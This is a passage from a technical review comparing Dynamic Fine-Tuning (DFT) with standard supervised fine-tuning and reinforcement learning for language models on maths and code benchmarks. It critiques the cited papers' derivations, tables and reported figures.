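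This task leaves out much of what distinguishes reinforcement learning from imitation. A token's reward does not depend on what follows it, so opening with "It" gets no reward even if the answer turns out correct, and matching "The" gets as much as matching "14". The model also never has to continue from its own text, so it gets no practice at recovering from a bad step. On its own, it would write "The answer is" only 16% of the time, but training supplies those words on every pass. SFT has both limitations too. DFT differs from SFT in how it scores each imitated token, and the version people actually use resembles training with a checker less than the version in the derivation does.

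### Earlier uses of the model's own probability

Pang and He had already weighted example text by the model's own probability in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021). Their method, GOLD, treats the examples as a record of past behaviour and uses them for offline reinforcement learning, which draws no new samples. Because people wrote the examples, GOLD needs an importance weight, the model's probability divided by the human writers' probability $\pi_h$, to correct for the difference between the two.

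The distribution $\pi_h$ is unknown, so GOLD assumes that each of the N examples has probability 1/N. To distinguish DFT from GOLD, Wu and colleagues object to GOLD's reliance on an unknown distribution and call the 1/N assumption restrictive. They present their own result as an exact equivalence between the SFT gradient and a policy gradient.

The distinction is smaller than it sounds. Dividing the model's probability π by 1/N gives Nπ, and since N is the same for every example, it only changes the learning rate and leaves the same relative weights as DFT. The derivation by Wu and colleagues also assumes that the expert always gives the single answer in the dataset. With one answer per prompt, this leads to the same relative weights as assuming 1/N. If GOLD also assigns a reward of 1 to each example token, its gradient and DFT's differ only by a constant factor. The equivalence is exact,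 but it takes only one line of algebra. Wu and colleagues' more substantial additions are their criticism of SFT and their experiments on recent language models.

Wu and colleagues offer a second explanation for why DFT might work, which does not rely on policy gradients. They relate it to *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020), in which Sasaki and Yamashina trained a policy to imitate examples that included poor behaviour. Sasaki and Yamashina reasoned that actions that are hard to model are more likely to be mistakes, so they weighted each action by a previously trained policy's confidence in it.

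DFT takes each token's weight from the model being trained, so the weight changes during training. Suppose a correct token starts with a probability of 0.05 in the two-token vocabulary from the previous section. Raising it to 0.5 takes about 6 times as many steps under DFT as under SFT, and would take 20 times as many if the weight stayed fixed at 0.05. Compared with a fixed weight, the changing weight lets the model learn a correct token faster when it starts with a low probability. But the model also learns an unlikely token faster when that token is a common error in the data, because every increase in the token's probability also increases its weight.

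This explanation requires only that unlikely tokens be worse training targets on average. Whether they are can depend on the dataset and model, so this explanation fits the method's mixed results better than the claim that SFT itself is flawed.

### SFT as a lower bound on reward

In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Qin and Springenberg showed that SFT on correct answers maximises a lower bound on the average reward, and then asked how to tighten the bound. Zhu and colleagues restate the proof and use it to analyse DFT.

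Let the reward R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, let J be the model's average reward, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the distribution that produced the training answers. Importance sampling rewrites J as an average over that distribution:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

For any positive number u, it is true that u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio gives

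$$J \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

Only $\log \pi_\theta$ changes during training, so raising the right-hand side is the same as running SFT on the correct answers. The two sides are equal when the model gives each correct answer the same probability as the reference distribution does. The gap between them widens quickly as the model moves away from that distribution. When the ratio u is 0.5, 1 + log u is 0.31, and when u is 0.01, it is −3.6.

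The bound becomes adjustable with the introduction of a third distribution q, called the auxiliary distribution:

$$J \;\ge\; \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} q(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right)$$

Setting q to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ recovers the SFT bound, while setting it to the model's current distribution makes the bound exact. In training, each example is weighted by $q/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) is based on this theory, which is why it needs the probabilities of a reference model. The weight is a ratio of two probabilities for the same answer, so it does not vanish merely because the answer is long. Small differences still accumulate, though, and a ratio of 1.01 at each of 400 tokens multiplies up to about 53.

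Zhu and colleagues call this framework reward-weighted regression and show that DFT, in its whole-answer form, is another special case. Its q is proportional to the reference probability times the model's current probability:

$$q(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \text{correct})\;\mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y)\big)$$

The stop-gradient has a natural role here. It holds q fixed during one update, and the next update recomputes it from the new model.

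Their main theorem is that DFT gives a strictly tighter lower bound than SFT whenever the model's probability varies across the correct answers in the data. They prove this by comparing the plain average of log π with an average that gives likelier answers more weight. The second average is higher because log π rises with π, unless π is the same for every answer, in which case the two are equal.

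The same paper also states that the DFT bound is "tight only when" the model's probability is constant across those answers. This is compatible with the theorem, even though DFT would then have its advantage exactly where its bound is loose. The theorem compares DFT with SFT, while this statement compares the DFT bound with the actual reward. As the probabilities become less even, both bounds could loosen, with SFT's loosening faster.

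But neither statement holds in general. The proof omits the terms of the bound that do not involve the parameters being trained. Zhu and colleagues correctly note that this is harmless within one update, because constants do not affect the gradient. However, the omitted terms depend on q, which differs between SFT and DFT, so a comparison of the two bounds has to include them. The table below includes them for one prompt with two correct answers, A and B, where the data contain no incorrect answers.

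| Share of A and B in the data | Model's probability of A and B | Average reward J | SFT bound | DFT bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 80%, 20% | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

When A and B are equally common in the data, the DFT bound is 1 + log J, so it depends on the total probability of the correct answers, not on how evenly the model divides it. The first two rows have the same DFT bound, although the probabilities are equal in only one of them. Even in that row, the bound is well below the reward. In the third row, the bound equals the reward although the probabilities are very uneven.

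The last row is a counterexample to the theorem. The model matches the data, so the SFT bound is exact and the DFT bound is lower, even though the model's probabilities vary. Leaving out the missing terms, as the proof does, would give −0.50 for SFT and −0.30 for DFT, which reverses the order. The theorem does hold when every example is equally common, as in the usual dataset with one answer per prompt. Its conclusion is right for most practical cases, although the proof does not establish it.

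It is less clear that the result matters for training. For the 400-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token, both bounds on the average reward are about −88. The average reward cannot fall below 0, so neither bound helps estimate it, and an improved bound of −80 would not help either. The same problem applies to long answers in general.

The theorem also concerns whole-answer weights, the scheme that left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.75. Zhu and colleagues write that they extend their analysis to tokens by distributing each answer's weight across its positions, but ordinary DFT does not do this. The theorem therefore does not cover the token version, which produced the evidence for DFT.

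Their experimental support for the framework is also indirect. They treat a model's final accuracy as a stand-in for the tightness of its bound. On medical questions, their variant of DFT, which adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, scored higher than SFT, and a reinforcement-learning method called DAPO scored higher still. They take this order as confirmation. But unmodified DFT scored below SFT on the same questions, although the theorem gives it the tighter bound.

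Zhu and colleagues attribute that failure to a feedback loop. DFT gives more weight to examples the model already finds likely, training makes those examples likelier still, and their weight grows again. With whole-answer weights of 0.9 and 0.1, two examples are worth only about 1.2 equally weighted ones by the standard formula for effective sample size. This part of their account follows from the weights alone, not from the lower bound, and it applies to individual tokens as well as whole answers. For tokens, the loop weakens as the probability p approaches 1, because the push on a token scales with p(1 − p).

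## Controlled comparisons with standard fine-tuning on the same data

Experiments that change only the loss are needed to test whether DFT produces better models, because neither the policy-gradient derivation nor the lower bound establishes that it does. Wu and colleagues ran such comparisons on maths, code, and maths problems with images. DFT beat SFT in most of them, by more than 13 points on two of the maths models, and other groups have reproduced the maths result. The lead is harder to interpret, because SFT barely improved the two models on which it is largest.

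### The main experiment

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models (models not trained to follow instructions) on 100,000 examples drawn at random from NuminaMath-CoT. This public dataset has about 860,000 maths problems with worked solutions, ranging from Chinese school exercises to international olympiads. Training used AdamW with both losses, in batches of 256 examples, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per example and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each run made one pass over the data, or about 390 steps.

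The tests were five sets of maths problems: Math500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, and the American competitions AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Each model answered every problem 16 times, with up to 4,096 tokens per answer. The table gives Avg@16, averaged over the five tests.

| Model | Base | SFT | DFT | DFT's lead over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 | 1.41 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 | 4.69 |
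| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 | 8.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 | 13.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 | 13.53 |

DFT scored higher than both SFT and the base model in all 25 model-test pairings. SFT scored below the base model in seven of them, including AIME 2024 for four of the five models. Three of the seven were with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base | SFT | DFT |
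|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 31.66 | 43.76 | 64.89 |
| Minerva Math | 8.51 | 13.04 | 20.94 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.88 | 12.63 | 27.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.16 | 1.87 | 6.87 |
| AMC 2023 | 19.38 | 18.75 | 38.13 |

Some of these differences are tiny. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 16 attempts at each give 480 answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's drop from 6.68% to 2.48% means 12 correct answers instead of 32, but the LLaMA models' drops amount to one or two answers. AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 together have only 70 problems but make up 40% of the average.

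Wu and colleagues suggest that SFT performed worse than the base model because of overfitting. That seems doubtful, since training used each example only once, which left little room for memorizing particular solutions. The Qwen models had already been trained heavily on mathematics, and SFT may instead have replaced their way of working through problems with the dataset's more uneven style.

The base models score lower than their knowledge would suggest. Li and colleagues found that four of these five models, all but LLaMA-3.2-3B, gave the target tokens in NuminaMath solutions a mean probability of 0.76 to 0.81 before fine-tuning, yet their base scores range from 1% to 21%. Predicting the next token of an existing solution is much easier than writing a solution, but part of the gap probably comes from format. The test prompts used a chat template, which a base model may handle badly, and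 a correct solution is marked wrong if the checker cannot find the final answer. Fine-tuning on any worked solutions would help with these problems, so the gains over the base model overstate how much mathematics the models learn with either loss. The comparison between the losses is less affected because both were used to train on the same solutions.

Wu and colleagues express DFT's gain over the base model as a multiple of SFT's gain, but four of the five multiples in their text disagree with their table. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they give 5.9, but the gains in the table are 15.66 and 2.09 points, a ratio of about 7.5. They give 3.8 instead of 6.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1.58 instead of 2.2 for DeepSeekMath-7B, and 1.4 instead of 1.7 for LLaMA-3.2-3B. All four errors understate DFT's advantage. The multiples are also a poor measure because they divide by a small number. If SFT had scored one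 point lower on the 1.5B model, the ratio would be 14 instead of 7.5. The text also reports that SFT gained 1.86 points on AMC 2023 for the 7B model, where the table shows a loss of 1.87.

Another inconsistency gives a rough idea of the noise. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, what appears to be the same DFT setting averages 31.58 in the main results and 30.67 in a later table, and its AMC 2023 score differs by more than four points. Both averages are compared with the 30.28 scored by iw-SFT, Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted method. DFT's lead over iw-SFT on this model is therefore within the noise, but its lead over SFT is far too large for noise to explain.

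On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, iw-SFT scored 39.60 and DFT 37.15. DFT led by 2.4 to 4.2 points on the other three models. So on the two models where DFT improved most over SFT, a different weighting did about as well. In theory, iw-SFT gives each answer a single weight, which makes its success on the 1.5B model hard to reconcile with the failure of the geometric mean on the same model.

### Learning rate, batch size and LoRA

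DFT shrinks the gradient, so SFT might have needed only a lower learning rate to match it. Wu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. DFT outperformed SFT at all four. Both losses did best at the two middle rates and noticeably worse at 10⁻⁵, so lowering SFT's rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ did not bring it closer to DFT. Batch sizes from 32 to 256 made little difference to either loss.

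Li and colleagues tried a wider range of learning rates, testing eight between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ on one model in each of their settings. They saw no notable change in performance between about 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is hard to reconcile with the drop that Wu's group saw at 10⁻⁵. Neither group found a learning rate at which SFT matched DFT.

DFT also outperformed SFT with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer resources because it freezes the model's weights and trains only small matrices added to them. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.87 after SFT and 32.90 after DFT, slightly higher than its score when DFT trained all the weights. LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 2.56 after SFT and 4.63 after DFT. Wu and colleagues report this second gain over SFT as 3.44 points, but it is 2.07, and 3.44 is the gain over the base model.

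### Replications on mathematics

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on four of the five models with their −p loss, which has the same gradient as DFT. They used about 67,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples and a limit of 3,072 tokens, and otherwise followed the original set-up closely. They also tested a simpler change, which keeps the ordinary SFT loss but skips every target token with a probability below 0.2.

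| Model | Base | SFT | SFT, skipping tokens below 0.2 | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

The SFT and −p scores are within about 1.5 points of the original ones. The variant that skips unlikely tokens keeps every remaining token at full SFT weight, so a token with probability 0.5 gets twice the weight it would under DFT, yet the variant still achieves nearly all of the gain. On these data, DFT's advantage comes mainly from ignoring unlikely tokens, and the exact shape of its weighting matters little.

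Li and colleagues found further support for this in a test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They ranked the training tokens by the base model's probability and trained on only part of the ranking. The bottom tenth accounted for most of SFT's shortfall. Training on only the top tenth gave the best results, whichever loss they used. The base model presumably gave those tokens probabilities close to 1 already, so it could learn almost nothing from them about how to solve a problem. The improvement must therefore come largely from strengthening what the model already does.

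Zhu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with a base score of 12.61, and varied the amount of NuminaMath data. Three of their six printed averages do not match the individual test scores, so the table gives both the printed and recalculated averages.

| Training examples | SFT, as printed | DFT, as printed | SFT, recomputed | DFT, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16.73 | 27.77 | 16.73 | 27.37 |
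| 30,000 | 19.93 | 27.66 | 19.13 | 27.66 |
| 100,000 | 19.15 | 26.04 | 19.15 | 26.84 |

DFT's score hardly changes between 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At a batch size of 256, 10,000 examples take only 39 steps, so DFT achieves nearly all of its gain in a very short run. In the original experiment, accuracy under every method also levelled off well before the data ran out. This again looks more like improving how the model answers than teaching it new mathematics. SFT improves a little with more data, which narrows DFT's lead from about 10.6 points to 7.7.

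DFT's advantage over SFT seems to grow with model size. Li and colleagues trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same maths data, using lower learning rates for the two largest. The lead of −p over SFT was modest at 3 billion parameters and increased with each larger model.

*RIFT* (2026) compares SFT and DFT on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from a strong reasoning model's solutions. The model averaged 21.3 after SFT and 42.0 after DFT across seven maths tests, with eight answers per problem. But after training only on MATH, a set of competition problems, models did worse than their base models on the harder tests with either loss. Some of DFT's lead over SFT therefore comes from doing less damage to what a model could already do.

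Agreement among these groups shows that the effect is real in this set-up, but is weaker evidence about other set-ups. The groups use the same dataset and most of the same tests, and several use the same training settings. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) also draws its examples from NuminaMath-CoT and compares SFT with DFT on the original five models, all from 2024, plus Qwen3-4B-Base. The training limit of 2,048 tokens excludes the long chains of reasoning that developers now use to train many models.

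### Sampling temperature and reliability

Wu's, Li's and Zhu's groups all sampled answers at temperature 1.0 in their maths comparisons. Temperature is the number by which the logits are divided before the softmax. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a lower one shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87.

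Sampling at high temperature makes long solutions more likely to fail, because a single badly chosen token can ruin one. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and the model has a 0.5% chance of making a fatal error at each. It then has a 37% chance of finishing without one. If training cuts the chance of error per token to 0.1%, that rises to 82%, even with no improvement in the model's mathematical ability. *PriFT* (2026) reports that DFT pushes tokens that already have strong support closer to certainty than SFT does. This should reduce such errors and so raise DFT's score in a test at temperature 1.0.

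Pass@16 could help separate reliability from ability, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 16 answers is correct. If DFT mainly makes a model more reliable, its lead over SFT should be much smaller in Pass@16 than in Avg@16. The scores from all three groups are averages over 16 answers, so they cannot be used to check this.

Greater reliability is useful because most users see only one answer. But sampling at a lower temperature might give an SFT model some of the same benefit without changing its training. Comparisons made only at temperature 1.0 leave this possibility open. Choosing the best temperature separately for each model would control for it.

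### Better data, longer training and smaller leads

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote for the OpenR1-Math-220k dataset. They made three passes over a version with about 45,000 problems, from which another group had removed wrong solutions and those longer than 8,192 tokens. SFT reached 29.16 and DFT reached 38.19.

SFT scored 11 points higher here than on NuminaMath-CoT, so changing the data and training for longer helped nearly as much as changing the loss. DFT gained 6.6 points, and its lead shrank from 13.6 to 9.0. We would expect a smaller lead if DFT works partly by ignoring poor training targets, because cleaner solutions contain fewer of them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the extra passes. The other training details stayed the same, and if they include the 2,048-token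 limit, the longer solutions did not fit.

One pass over the data may also be too little for SFT, as Ren and colleagues found with long solutions. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) compares the two losses over one to four passes, training LLaMA-3.1-8B on MATH and evaluating it on the usual five tests.

| Passes over the data | SFT | −p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.49 | 10.02 |
| 2 | 7.48 | 10.10 |
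| 3 | 10.40 | 10.81 |
| 4 | 9.40 | 10.76 |

After three passes the gap is down to 0.4 points, and SFT is ahead on Math500, with 27.20 against 25.50. But from the second pass on, every SFT score on AMC 2023 is a multiple of 2.5, the value of one problem out of 40, and the Math500 scores are multiples of 0.2. Averages over 16 answers would rarely come out so evenly. These SFT scores look as if they come from a single answer per problem, possibly generated at a lower temperature. If so, the change in testing may explain part of the narrowing of the gap.

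More data can also favor SFT. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two losses on synthetic tasks where the difficulty and amount of data can be controlled separately. DFT did better when there were too few examples for their difficulty. As the data grew, DFT levelled off sooner and SFT eventually overtook it. In the NuminaMath experiments, SFT was still well behind at 100,000 examples, so for maths models any such crossover would take more data than that, if it happens at all.

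DFT's lead over SFT is also smaller in *GFT* (2026) than in most of the original maths results. On each of three models, DFT beat SFT on five of six benchmarks, but its average lead was 0.8 to 3.2 points. Another model scored lower after DFT than its base version on five of the six benchmarks.

### Image-based maths and code

To compare the methods on problems with diagrams, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts images, for one pass over the WeThink dataset. DFT scored slightly higher than standard fine-tuning on all three tests.

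| Test | Base | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 33.83 | 35.66 | 37.54 |
| MathVision | 21.25 | 21.02 | 22.30 |
| WeMath | 4.10 | 23.33 | 23.71 |

On WeMath, DFT and SFT both improved on the base model by more than 19 points, and their scores differed by 0.38 points. As with LoRA, the paper's comparison of DFT with SFT uses DFT's gain over the base model, which is 3.71 points on MathVerse, where DFT leads SFT by 1.88 points.

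For the code experiments, Wu and colleagues used 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts with several rated responses to each, and kept only the best-rated response. HumanEval tests short Python programs, and MultiPL-E covers eight programming languages.

| Model | Test | Base | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HumanEval | 43.3 | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MultiPL-E | 40.05 | 39.10 | 41.84 |
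| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval | 52.4 | 51.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | MultiPL-E | 48.39 | 50.52 | 53.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MultiPL-E | 57.76 | 57.62 | 62.30 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so DFT's 4.2-point lead over SFT on Qwen2.5-3B is seven problems. More than half of DFT's largest lead, 12.8 points on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, comes from SFT scoring 7.3 points below the base model; DFT scored 5.5 points above it. SFT did better than DFT in JavaScript on all three models.

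UltraFeedback is not well suited to teaching a model to program. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 75,000 examples written for coding, SFT raised its average score on four tests from 63.6 to 74.7, and the −p loss raised it to 77.8. With suitable data, the −p loss was still better, but its advantage of about 3 points was much smaller than the 11 points gained with SFT.

Results on other models are less favorable to DFT. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) compares DFT with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on three benchmarks of short Python tasks: HumanEval, its stricter version HumanEval+, and MBPP.

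| Model | Base | LoRA fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 26.38 | 30.19 | 32.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.50 | 43.22 | 42.22 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.70 | 45.72 | 40.04 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the newest of the three, standard fine-tuning (SFT) gained 6 points and DFT gained almost nothing. DFT did better at coding in *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), where training on UltraFeedback raised the same model's average code score from 58.92 to 63.72. However, its average across twelve reasoning measures fell from 42.24 to 35.25. Both figures come from a single run. SFT has also beaten DFT outside coding on a Qwen3 model. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) reports that, for an insurance model based on Qwen3-14B, DFT on long worked reasoning produced smaller gains than SFT.

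## Comparison with reinforcement learning and other reward-based training

The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning motivated DFT, but outperforming SFT on the same examples doesn't show that DFT closes it. Wu and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They sampled four answers from the base model for each of 100,000 maths questions at temperature 1.0, and an automatic checker kept the correct ones, about 140,000 of the 400,000. They used these correct answers for both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and DFT. For DPO, they built 100,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the same samples. PPO and GRPO generated new answers throughout training, with four per question for GRPO. The table gives Avg@16 scores and includes the earlier DFT run on NuminaMath solutions.

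| Method | Training answers | Math500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs of the model's own | 46.89 | 11.53 | 22.86 | 4.58 | 30.16 | 23.20 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model's own, correct only | 48.23 | 14.19 | 22.29 | 4.37 | 30.78 | 23.97 |
| PPO | New samples | 56.10 | 15.41 | 26.33 | 7.50 | 37.97 | 28.66 |
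| DFT | NuminaMath solutions | 64.89 | 20.94 | 27.08 | 6.87 | 38.13 | 31.58 |
| GRPO | New samples | 62.86 | 18.93 | 28.62 | 8.34 | 41.25 | 32.00 |
| DFT | The model's own, correct only | 64.71 | 25.16 | 30.93 | 7.93 | 48.44 | 35.43 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that DFT can be a more efficient alternative to reinforcement learning, particularly where sampling answers during training takes a lot of compute. But the best result in the table required 400,000 sampled answers and a checker. Only the run on NuminaMath solutions used neither sampled answers nor a checker.

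### The same answers with a different loss

The best-controlled comparison is between DFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because both used the same filtered answers and training settings. DFT scored 11.46 points higher. Together with the earlier results on NuminaMath solutions, this result allows a comparison between the effect of the loss and the effect of the data.

| Training answers | SFT | DFT | DFT's lead |
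|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath solutions | 18.01 | 31.58 | 13.57 |
| The model's own correct answers | 23.97 | 35.43 | 11.46 |

Switching to the model's own answers added 6.0 points under SFT and 3.9 under DFT, so the choice of loss mattered more here than the choice of data. DFT's lead over SFT on the model's own answers is surprisingly large, because one explanation for DFT's success is that it ignores another author's unfamiliar phrasing, and here the model wrote every token itself.

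A short calculation suggests another explanation. Suppose a model trains on tokens drawn from its own distribution, with no checker. The average SFT gradient is then zero, because the model already matches the data. The average DFT gradient is not:

$$\sum_j p_j\,\nabla p_j \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_j p_j^2$$

The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent draws give the same token, and it is highest when one token has all the probability. DFT therefore shifts probability toward the token that is already most likely, even when the training answers contain no information about what is correct. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the average update raises only the first token's logit.

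Some of DFT's 11-point lead could therefore come from this sharpening, and the checker may contribute little. Training DFT on all 400,000 answers, right and wrong, would show how much of the lead comes from sharpening, but Wu and colleagues do not report such a run.

### How much depends on the sampling temperature

Sharpening matters most when the model is sampled at high temperature, as it was in Wu and colleagues' tests. *GFT* reports results for the same model trained on the same dataset, but sampled at temperature 0.5. Three of its tests correspond to tests in the DFT paper.

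| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH, at 1.0 | MATH, at 0.5 | Minerva Math, at 1.0 | Minerva Math, at 0.5 | AMC 2023, at 1.0 | AMC 2023, at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.66 | 46.54 | 8.51 | 10.51 | 19.38 | 30.16 |
| SFT | 43.76 | 60.66 | 13.04 | 23.99 | 18.75 | 31.25 |
| DFT | 64.89 | 64.35 | 20.94 | 23.75 | 38.13 | 36.40 |
| GRPO | 62.86 | 65.97 | 18.93 | 21.17 | 41.25 | 44.84 |

DFT's scores are almost the same at both temperatures, while SFT's are far higher at 0.5. DFT's average lead over SFT across the three tests falls from 16.1 points to 2.9. We would expect this if DFT mostly sharpens the model's distribution, as a lower temperature does.

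The evidence is indirect, since different groups trained the models and *GFT* may use a larger selection of MATH problems. Still, the pattern is the same on all three tests, so the large leads over SFT at temperature 1.0 may be much smaller at the lower temperatures people often use. DFT's lead over rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues measured only at 1.0, may also be smaller at those temperatures.

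### DFT against PPO and GRPO

In the comparison with PPO and GRPO, the methods differ in much more than the loss. All three used the same starting model and tests, and apparently the same questions. PPO and GRPO trained on answers the model generated as it changed, while DFT trained on the filtered set, which came entirely from the starting model. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for DFT and 10⁻⁶ for PPO and GRPO. Lower rates are normal in reinforcement learning, but Wu and colleagues don't report trying other rates for PPO and GRPO. They also don't report training time, the number of reinforcement learning steps or how many times they repeated each run.

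DFT and GRPO may have used about the same amount of computation to generate answers. If GRPO made one pass over 100,000 questions, it generated 400,000 answers, as many as DFT's filtered set required. DFT would still have been simpler to run, because the group could generate all the answers beforehand and then train on only a third of them.

Groups of four are also small for GRPO. A question provides no training signal when all the answers in its group receive the same reward. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, all four answers are wrong in 66% of groups. With eight answers, the figure is 43%.

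DFT on the filtered answers beat GRPO on every test except AIME 2024, where GRPO got two more answers right out of 480. One short DFT run can therefore match a particular GRPO run on this model, but this comparison doesn't establish which method would do better with equal compute and equally careful tuning.

DFT on NuminaMath solutions scored within 0.42 points of GRPO, a smaller gap than the 0.9 points between the two scores Wu and colleagues report for that DFT setting. This is the more relevant result for anyone without a checker. However, DFT needed 100,000 written solutions, whereas GRPO needed only the final answers.

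### A second comparison with GRPO

*GFT* compares DFT with GRPO on four models. DFT used 100,000 NuminaMath examples, while GRPO used 10,000 questions with eight sampled answers each. The table gives averages over six maths tests, calculated from the individual scores.

| Model | Base | DFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
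| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 36.6 | 40.8 | 37.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.0 | 32.4 | 37.3 |

DFT and GRPO again perform about equally on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the only model that Wu and colleagues used for this comparison. Neither method is consistently better on the other models. GRPO barely improved the DeepSeek model, and DFT made the LLaMA model worse than it was before training.

*GFT* describes this set-up as aligning the total volume of training, meaning that the number of answers was roughly the same. GRPO used a tenth as many questions as DFT and none of the written solutions, but it had to generate 80,000 answers, while DFT generated none. Wu and colleagues held the questions fixed and let the number and source of the answers vary. Only their comparison with rejection-sampling fine-tuning used identical training text. Neither group matched compute, and all the models date from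 2024, so the results provide little evidence of how DFT compares with reinforcement learning on current models.

The LLaMA result may have occurred because the training solutions differed from how the model already answered. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the loss is not enough for stronger models already trained to follow instructions when the training answers are far from what those models would write. Xu Yang, the corresponding author of the DFT paper, also worked on this one.

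Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrite the training answers as well. At each step, they combine two sets of next-token probabilities from the same model, the first computed with the reference answer in the prompt and the second without it. The combination relies mostly on the first set where it clearly favors one token, and on the second where several tokens would be acceptable. They then discard incorrect rewritten answers, so this method also uses a correctness check. They report better results than DPO and a related preference method, SimPO, with less compute.

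Token weights and rewards can be combined. *GFT* proposes a method that trains on groups of answers from the dataset, a stronger model and the model itself, and scores each answer relative to its group. The method also multiplies a token's loss by its probability p when p is below a threshold. *GFT* tests the two parts separately on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table shows the average score across AMC 2023, MATH and OlympiadBench.

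| | Without token weights | With token weights |
|---|---|---|
| Without scored groups | 38.8 | 42.1 |
| With scored groups | 45.5 | 49.0 |

The weights added about 3.4 points with or without the groups, and the groups added about twice as much. The groups supply new answers as well as rewards, so the rewards may account for only part of the groups' gain. Developers can also run GRPO after DFT. In *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), this sequence averaged 33.57 on the original five tests, about 2 points above DFT alone.

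### Importance-weighted SFT

Wu and colleagues also used Qin and Springenberg's method, iw-SFT, to train all five of their models on NuminaMath solutions and one of those models on the filtered answers.

| Model and training answers | iw-SFT | DFT | DFT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, NuminaMath | 2.26 | 4.65 | 2.39 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 6.87 | 11.02 | 4.15 |
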